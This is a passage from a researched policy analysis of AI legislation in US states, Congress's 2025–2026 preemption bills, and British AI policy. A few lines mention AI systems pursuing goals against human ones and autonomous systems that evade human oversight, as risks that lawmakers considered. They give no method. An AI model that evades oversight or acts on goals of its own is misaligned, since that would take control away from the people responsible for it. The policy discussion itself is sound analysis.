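Hochul signed the last two laws eight days before the RAISE Act. New York clearly added catastrophic-risk provisions to present-harm ones rather than replacing them, but none of these present-harm laws deals with biased decisions on jobs, loans or housing. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, but in 2025 the state did not pass a general law like Colorado's. Events in California and Colorado count against the view that the RAISE Act crowded out such a law. California's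 bills on automated decisions began failing before its first frontier bill existed, and Colorado narrowed its law without having a frontier bill.

Illinois has both present-harm and catastrophic-risk provisions. Since January 2026 its civil-rights law has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and that year Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier law. Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (2026) describes the yearly outside audits in the frontier law as the first of their kind. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, says that the audits begin in 2028 and that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

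### How many bills, and on what

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, has the longest series of counts. It counts any bill related to AI, including those on government use. It found fewer than 200 bills in 2023 and published later figures in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) and *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

| Year | Introduced | Enacted | Enacted, by subject | Frontier laws among those enacted |
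|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | No breakdown | None |
| 2025 | About 1,200 | 144 | 67 on deepfakes; 28 with duties for private companies | 2, or 1.4% |
| 2026 | Close to 100 on chatbots alone | At least 12 on chatbots alone | Partial | Illinois's law, plus amendments in New York |

The chatbot figures come from Engine and cover 34 states. They are a minimum for one subject, so they are not evidence of a decline from 2025.

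*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, uses narrower criteria. It covers 210 bills from 2025, in 42 states, that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Twenty of these passed or were awaiting signature. Bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9% of the total, compared with 3.8% on chatbots and 11.7% on high-risk AI or automated decisions. Another 5.4% concerned "AI safety". Even if all of those dealt with catastrophic risk, they and the frontier bills together would make up only 8.3% of the total.

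Frontier-risk provisions were therefore a small part of state lawmaking in 2025, whichever count one uses. They also came from legislatures that were active on AI. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 38 major actions on AI in California through the end of 2025, 16 in Texas, and 15 each in Illinois and New York. Three of these four states now have a frontier law, though large states pass more laws of every kind.

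Totals like these also don't show cuts to existing law. Colorado's SB 26-189 counts as one of the AI laws enacted in 2026, although it repealed a stronger one.

States' choice of subjects also reflects what they expect the federal government to tolerate. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) notes that Trump's December 2025 order named child safety among the areas federal law should leave to the states, and suggests that the order therefore deterred child-safety bills less. Chatbot bills may have benefited from that exemption, while the order targeted discrimination laws like Colorado's.

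### Eighteen committee reports

Many states ask a committee to study AI before they legislate. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for such committees in all 50 states, found them in 31, and analysed the 18 that had published a report. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents, mostly academic. They matched each risk that a report explicitly mentioned to one or more of the catalogue's 24 categories. A sentence saying that personal data might leak counted, but one saying that privacy was important did not. They gave a passing remark the same weight as a chapter.

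| Risk | Share of committee reports | Share of the catalogue's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Fraud and scams | 44% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Eight of the 18 reports discussed misinformation, and none addressed AI pursuing goals of its own. The study puts the share discussing cyberattacks and weapons at 13% in its text but 16% in its table. The table is more likely to be right, since three of 18 is 16.7% and no whole number of reports would give 13%.

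The reports barely mention catastrophic risk, so it can hardly have displaced other harms from them. Present harms still got less attention than AI's promised benefits. In each of nine areas, the researchers gave each report up to two points for how fully it covered AI's benefits and up to two for how fully it covered the risks. For government services, the 18 reports together earned 30 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks. Industry was also well represented among the advisers. In New Jersey's work, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies. Leach found a similar emphasis on benefits in the Senate hearings.

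The sample omits New York, and its California entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, not the 2025 expert report on frontier models that preceded SB 53. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the catalogue is also uneven, because the catalogue's documents are meant to list risks and committee reports have other purposes. Legislatures can also act on risks that their committees did not mention. Illinois's task force did not mention AI pursuing its own goals in its 2024 report, but two years later the state passed the frontier law with the strictest audit rule in the country.

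## Federal bills that would override state AI laws

Congress could make many of these state laws unenforceable, because the US Constitution places valid federal law above state law. For example, if a state required a yearly bias audit of hiring software and Congress then barred states from enforcing any rule on AI, employers could ignore the audit rule even if the state never repealed it. Job applicants would lose that protection unless Congress wrote an audit rule of its own. Congress can also preempt state law more narrowly by setting a minimum and letting states go further, as it does with the minimum wage.

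Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. Their first proposals offered no federal safety rules in return, but several bills in 2026 did. Those bills are the most direct American test of whether lawmakers would trade present-harm provisions for frontier-risk provisions. Whether a bill makes that trade depends on which state laws it would override. Replacing California's SB 53 with a federal version swaps one frontier-risk provision for another, but a bill that also suspends state laws on deepfakes or hiring software would remove present-harm provisions.

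| Proposal | Frontier-risk duties | State laws overridden | State laws spared | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Nearly all laws that single out AI | Criminal laws and general laws | 10 years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | None directly, but states face lawsuits and loss of funds | Child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, in the law it asks Congress to pass | Until a president revokes it |
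| White House framework, March 2026 | None | Laws that place "undue burdens" on AI | General laws on fraud, children and consumers | No limit given |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits | Laws on the development of AI models | General laws and laws on the use of AI | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus federal orders to halt a model | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | General laws, laws on the use of AI, protection of minors, and states' own use | No expiry date |

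### Preemption with nothing in return

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's discrimination law and many state rules on chatbots and election deepfakes, as well as any state frontier law. Charlie Bullock, who studies severe risks from advanced AI at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

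Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, but the exceptions would not have covered laws that placed an undue burden on AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal because she thought it left children and artists exposed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). Concern about present harms had enough support in Congress to defeat a proposal that the president's party had put in its main bill of the year.

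Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered using the annual defence bill to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, used a hearing on chatbot safety to argue that states must remain free to protect their residents. The final defence bill did not include preemption.

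Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order instead created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* describes funding terms discussed that autumn, under which a state could stay eligible by having no AI laws or by signing a binding agreement not to enforce them during the year for which it sought money.

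The exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI apply only to the federal law that officials are to draft under the order, so the task force may still sue over a child-safety law. The order has no exception for discrimination laws, and it criticises Colorado's by name. EPIC has contested each federal preemption effort since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

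In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. States would have kept their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, but they could not have regulated AI development. The framework's only request on frontier models was that security agencies have enough expertise to understand them.

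None of these three proposals imposed a duty on frontier developers, so they cannot have replaced present-harm provisions with frontier-risk ones. Their sponsors wanted fewer state rules of both kinds.

A bill that preempts state AI laws can also include present-harm provisions. An early 2026 draft published by Senator Blackburn's office combined a preemption section with rights over a person's voice and likeness and rules for tracing the origin of AI-made content. It would also have stopped AI companies from claiming that training on copyrighted work is fair use. It would not have preempted state laws of general application.

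### The bargain of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months seeking a Democratic partner for a preemption bill. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and that she gave the model's hacking ability as her reason. Fear of severe harm from frontier models thus helped preemption gain its first important Democratic sponsor. This is the best evidence of a trade in the American record, because Bullock names both sides' concessions. Obernolte accepted federal duties on developers, and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

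The Great American AI Act came out on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main subjects as model safety and effects on the workforce. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frontier developers above SB 53's revenue threshold would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents by SB 53's deadlines. Organisations licensed by CAISI would audit these developers and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

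The drafters copied some of SB 53's wording almost exactly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes some changes, including a different penalty structure. The licensed auditors are the biggest addition. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence. He also points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million.

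The draft also contained present-harm provisions. It would have doubled the maximum fine for several kinds of fraud to $2 million and increased penalties when the offender used AI. Employers planning mass layoffs, who must already give 60 days' notice, would have had to describe in that notice any AI system that was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage of job losses due to it. The draft would therefore have added present-harm provisions to federal law, and any present-harm provisions lost would have been in state law.

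### California's training-data law under the June clause

Section 121 of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", with the main exception being laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model (The Daily Signal, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Laws of general application and common-law claims, such as a lawsuit over a defective product, would also have survived. For example, states could not have required companies to test models before release, but they could still have regulated how people use AI (Insurance Journal, 2026).

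California's AB 2013 is a harder case. It requires a company to post a summary of its training data on its website before offering an image generator to Californians, including whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. If an illustrator suspects that the company trained the generator on her work, the summary may help her decide whether to sue.

AB 2013 is not a law of general application, because it covers only developers of generative AI. It may also regulate development, which the draft defined as what a developer does with a model before deployment, specifically including training. AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data before release. California could reply that posting a web page is not training a model, and that the duty exists only because the company wants to offer a product to the public. If a court accepted that, the exception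 for deployment might keep the law from being overridden.

The sponsors expected the draft to override AB 2013. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists it among the laws to be overridden, on the ground that it burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. Large developers would instead publish federal reports on a model's intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks, but these would not have to describe the training data. The illustrator could still sue for copyright infringement, but for three years she would have less information to support her claim.

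Trahan's office also lists part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The June draft would replace that requirement with voluntary standards. The draft would thus trade present-harm provisions in both California laws for new frontier-risk provisions, though the trade is small if the office's list is complete.

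### The argument over the word "model"

The list may be incomplete, because no existing federal preemption law contains the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock argues that courts would consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, Bullock expects courts to override a law that "functions primarily to regulate development", even if it is worded as a regulation of use.

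A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock read "AI development" where the draft says "AI model development". The draft defined a model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that a system learns from data. Few companies train frontier models, but many more build products on them, and state laws often call both "developers". Under the draft, much of what the product builders do would count as deployment, which states could still regulate.

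| State law | Bullock | *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* | Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden, with federal versions |
| California AB 2013, training data | Almost certainly overridden | Parts probably overridden | Overridden |
| California SB 942, marks on AI content | Not discussed | Not discussed | Partly overridden |
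| Texas law against developing AI for child abuse images or unlawful deepfakes | Almost certainly overridden | Spared | Not listed |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Almost certainly overridden | Mostly spared | Not listed |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain | Spared | Not listed |

The reply has the better argument on Texas and Idaho. Texas's law bars its attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so it is hard to describe as a rule on model development. Idaho's law places duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public. An operator can meet them without retraining the model, by using filters, warnings, parental controls or a procedure for suicidal users. Idaho also exempts a model's developer from liability for another company's violations.

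The effect on Colorado's law is less clear, because the law covers makers of components for decision software, some of whom may train models. A court could strike down the duties on those companies and leave the rest, so an applicant rejected by software would probably keep her right to an explanation. But settling this in court could easily take much of a three-year suspension, and companies might stop complying in the meantime.

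### Who objected, and what the sponsors answered

Labour unions, consumer advocates and leading House Democrats opposed the draft within days. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Some technology firms praised it, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also found opponents in industry.

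Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, made the broadest case against the clause. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that companies using a model cannot see its training data or change its weights, so only the developer can correct it if it is biased or dangerous. A worker trying to prove discrimination may need records that only the developer has. States could ban employers from using AI altogether, but ARI considers that crude and unlikely.

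ARI is right about the records, but it understates what a state can do through rules on use. A state can require an employer to compare the software's rejection rates for men and women, which doesn't require access to the training data, and to stop using the software if the gap is unlawful. A chatbot operator can also block some harmful answers after the model has produced them. These measures are less thorough than changing the model, but they still protect people.

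The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, answered in a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that "Risks created by AI don’t stop at state lines." Trahan's office replied that general laws on civil rights, labour, copyright, child abuse images and privacy would all remain. State attorneys general could help enforce the new federal rules, and the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, praised the draft for "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children" in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft did preserve that ability for state rules on how AI is used, but it had no separate exception for children, so a state rule on how companies train chatbots for them would have been at risk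 of being overridden.

Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe also objected to the bargain. Bullock called the federal rules the best frontier framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He was most concerned about losing the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks will probably be greater. He also thought it made no political sense to give up child-safety laws for a bill with no child-safety provisions. He would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides only state frontier laws.

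### The narrower bill of July

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the same sponsors introduced a bill much closer to that, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would override state requirements on AI developers only for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and only where those requirements concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

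AB 2013 would remain in force under this version, because a summary of copyrighted training data is unrelated to catastrophic risk. So would California's rule on marking AI content and Colorado's law on automated decisions. The bill expressly preserves state laws on harm to minors, including those on self-harm, sexual content and age checks. It also preserves consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws where they regulate the use of AI.

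A state rule that requires developers to test for bias falls outside the bill's three catastrophic-risk areas, so it doesn't need an exception. The exception for laws on use could suggest otherwise if read alone, because it applies only to laws that place no substantive duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The bill also bars "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". A state might argue that SB 53 is not new, although the sponsors plainly want to replace it.

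The distinction between development and use also appears in an earlier model statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Its main objection was to state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models, and it too would have left states their powers over use, consumer protection and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act also separates catastrophic risk from other harms, and this second distinction is what protects the present-harm laws that the June draft would have suspended.

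The July bill divides developers into three tiers. All of them must have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
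| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also a licensed organisation to judge whether precautions are adequate |

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a loose standard because a developer can point to enormous benefits. The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A company could owe $10 million for each day it disobeyed an order, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

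The government had already restricted a model without such a procedure. Bullock recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and would let the affected company challenge the order in court.

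The July bill threatens far fewer state present-harm provisions than the June draft did, but it also drops the draft's own provisions on fraud and layoffs. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as one part of the larger framework, and The Daily Signal reports that Obernolte favours passing several bills. Still, the sponsors introduced the frontier part first, which could delay the rest. This is at most mild crowding out, since the fraud and layoff provisions had not become law.

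The bill would restrict the states more on frontier AI. Its preemption has no expiry date, so a state that later wanted stricter audits for catastrophic risk would need Congress to change the law.

### The Senate, Anthropic and the autumn proposals

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based largely on unnamed aides. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

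The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, so it was unclear whether it would replace only state frontier laws or also suspend present-harm laws. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which suggests a narrow bill, but his support for the 2025 moratorium suggests a broader one.

Cruz had scheduled a committee session to amend and vote on legislation before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In this small example, committee time was scarce, as critics of catastrophic-risk lawmaking would expect, but a present harm took priority.

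On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, a part that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. A frontier developer has an interest in a single federal rulebook, especially one with less demanding evaluators, so its preemption proposals deserve particular scrutiny.

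House plans in November would instead keep stronger state laws, making the federal rules a minimum. California could keep any requirement that went further than the federal one, and Congress could add frontier-risk provisions without asking states to give up anything. This would disappoint companies that want the same rules everywhere, which is the main benefit preemption offers them.

### What Congress has actually passed

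The Take It Down Act is the clearest present-harm law on AI of these years. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, six weeks before the Senate rejected the moratorium. Publishing an intimate image without consent carries up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and up to three if it shows a child. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up systems for removing such images. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, and the Act gives victims no new right to sue a platform that ignores them.

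The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate approved it unanimously. It won those votes without a frontier-risk provision and without suspending the states' own deepfake laws. The 2026 frontier bills have had less success. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) lists them among dozens of AI bills pending in September.

None of the federal preemption bills had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking record from September, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no further action. The Senate negotiators' bill, Anthropic's draft and the House plans of November were still proposals. The December 2025 executive order was in force, but the state laws it opposes remain valid unless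 a court or a legislature removes them. Any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

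## National strategies in the United Kingdom, South Korea and China

Critics accuse Britain more than any other country of letting catastrophic risks displace present harms, mainly because of the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yet since 2023 Parliament has passed laws on online safety and intimate deepfakes, but none on frontier models. South Korea put rules on both present harms and catastrophic risks into a single statute. China has binding rules on present harms and deals with frontier risks mostly through a voluntary framework.

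### Britain before the summit

| British document or event | Frontier risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Promises to assess long-term risks and study how to prevent catastrophe | Promises a transparency standard for government algorithms and new ethics guidance |
| White paper, March 2023 | Very little; one of its six examples of risk concerns cyberattacks | Five principles for regulators, including fairness |
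| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Three of four roundtables on risk | One of the four |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Continued support for the AI Safety Institute | Very little; mostly about growth |
| Renaming of the institute, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Adds a team on criminal misuse; excludes bias |

Catastrophic risk was part of British AI policy before the public alarm of 2023. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published 14 months before ChatGPT's release, ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning very capable machines whose goals conflict with human ones. They also promised to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

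The strategy also covered dangers "here and now", including deepfakes and targeted misinformation, but made only modest promises on present harms. An official commission on racial disparities had recommended that public bodies be required by law to disclose algorithms that affect significant decisions about people. Ministers promised only research towards a disclosure standard. In February 2024, three months after Bletchley, they made the standard compulsory for central government departments through policy, not law.

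The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) was mostly about present harms. It gave existing regulators five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Its examples of risk included pornographic deepfakes and a lender whose software offers people different terms because of their race or sex. But ministers wrote, "We will not put these principles on a statutory footing initially." They expected to later legally require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that this was unnecessary.

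The white paper applies this to an invented firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. The government would encourage the regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies to write joint guidance on detecting bias and giving applicants a way to complain. The firm would still have to obey the Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination in hiring, but the principles would add no duty to audit its software.

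The promised duty on regulators, a present-harm provision, never took effect. In March 2023, two months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, ministers said they were waiting because they feared that "onerous legislative requirements" would hold back innovation. They put the duty off again in February 2024, in a paper that also made a case for future binding rules on developers of the most capable systems, and they lost office that July. They delayed those rules too, which suggests that the same reluctance to regulate held back both, rather than that growing interest in frontier models crowded out the duty.

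### Three roundtables out of four

The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) scheduled four roundtables on risk for the first day. One dealt with misuse, including biological and cyber threats, another with unpredictable leaps in capability, and a third with loss of human control. The fourth combined election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

In an introduction with the same title, the UK government said the summit's focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", including misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. It considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's own policies. The summit was meant to complement that work, which in Britain included the white paper.

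The first part of this explanation is reasonable. A pathogen or an escaped AI system could cross borders quickly, while a rejected job applicant depends mainly on the law of one country. A two-day meeting of about 100 people also cannot cover everything. But the explanation relied on a separate process to deal with present harms such as discrimination, and the government had deliberately made that process weak by giving the white paper's principles on bias no legal force.

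More than 100 trade unions and civil-society groups criticised the Bletchley summit, according to Computer Weekly. The UK government's record of the event, the chair's statement, gives their criticism some support. It reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", though they also had a substantive discussion of wider social effects. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the summit mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but it was voluntary on both these issues and frontier risks.

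The Bletchley summit gave more time to catastrophe than to present harms, but it did not replace British legislation. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. It requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, whether a person or an AI system made the harmful material. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent. Because Parliament had been working on the bill since March 2022, its passage shows that the two agendas could coexist, but not how the summit affected later bills.

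### How the institute lost bias from its remit

Labour won the election of July 2024 and published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Its author was Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit as the previous prime minister's representative. Most of his 50 recommendations were about computing power, data, skills and wider use of AI. He backed the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up at the time of the summit to test frontier models. He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled growth through AI. Less than two years earlier, ministers had planned to make regulators consider fairness. The emphasis had shifted considerably, but to growth rather than catastrophic risk, since the plan imposed no duties on frontier developers either.

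A month later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change".

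Those two statements are hard to reconcile unless the institute had never worked on bias. Kyle (2025) took roughly that position in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, saying that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that security had been the focus from the start. But when the previous government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine every risk from bias and misinformation to losing control of AI completely, so bias was part of the remit even if it was perhaps never a large part of the work.

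The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports criticism of the change, including from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the growing role of defence, citing the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that using frontier models in national security creates its own dangers because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

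The government said it excluded bias so that the institute could concentrate on severe risks. This is the best British evidence that severe risks crowded out present harms, but the exclusion affected only research. The institute had no power to make rules about bias, so no employer's or lender's legal duties changed. The change also helped work on some present harms. A new criminal misuse team would study fraud and other crimes with the Home Office, and look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

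Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that bias work would go instead to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that funds ways of reducing discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are trustworthy. The competition had offered up to £400,000 in grants. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million, 250 times as much. Testing frontier models is expensive, so equal budgets would make little sense, but the government was funding little bias research through the programme it cited.

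Kyle also warned in his letter that danger could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so "security" still included loss of control. The institute therefore kept the most speculative part of its remit but gave up work on a documented harm. National security does not fully explain that choice. The timing suggests that American policy was also an influence, since the announcement came three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris and the American institute narrowed its own remit that June, but Kyle did not cite it as a reason.

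### The bill that did not arrive

In July 2024, the new government used the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, to promise frontier-risk provisions. Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, quotes its aim to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The government published no such bill in that session. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention a dedicated AI bill, as DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes. The speech did promise a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, which is a present-harm provision, and controlled trials in which businesses could test AI products.

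In June 2025, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The earlier offence covered sharing such an image, so someone who made one and kept it could escape prosecution. The new offence took effect in February 2026, a month after users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by making sexualised images of women.

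The same Act weakened another present-harm provision. British data-protection law had generally barred organisations from making important decisions about people by computer alone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legal authority. The Act allows such decisions more widely, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and ask for human intervention. An online lender, for example, can reject applicants automatically in more circumstances than before. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

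The Act contains no frontier-risk provisions, so, as in Colorado, lawmakers cut a protection against automated decisions without putting a frontier rule in its place. Ministers had considered abolishing the restriction on automated decisions altogether in a consultation of September 2021, the same month as the National AI Strategy, to make data easier to use and reduce the burden on business.

Alarm about frontier models rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, but the UK government had not settled on a response. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes disagreement within government over how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave a speech on increasingly powerful AI systems, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). According to the transcript, he said the government's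 responsibility began with "protecting people from new social harms". He cited the ban on making intimate images with AI and a planned social media ban for under-16s, then turned to frontier risks. At least in public, he treated the laws on social harms as a record to build on.

UK ministers planned to act on frontier risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to explore stronger protections in the bill, including against autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and to consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

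Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give ministers. Telecompaper describes it as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both could be right, because a power meant for investigating incidents may reach much further if it is loosely worded. Later regulations will largely determine what companies have to do.

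A month later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps. For example, the AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model before release, and no official has a dedicated power to stop a dangerous one. The committee also called for a digital rights framework with protections and remedies for the public, so it evidently did not think Parliament had to choose between frontier safety and digital rights.

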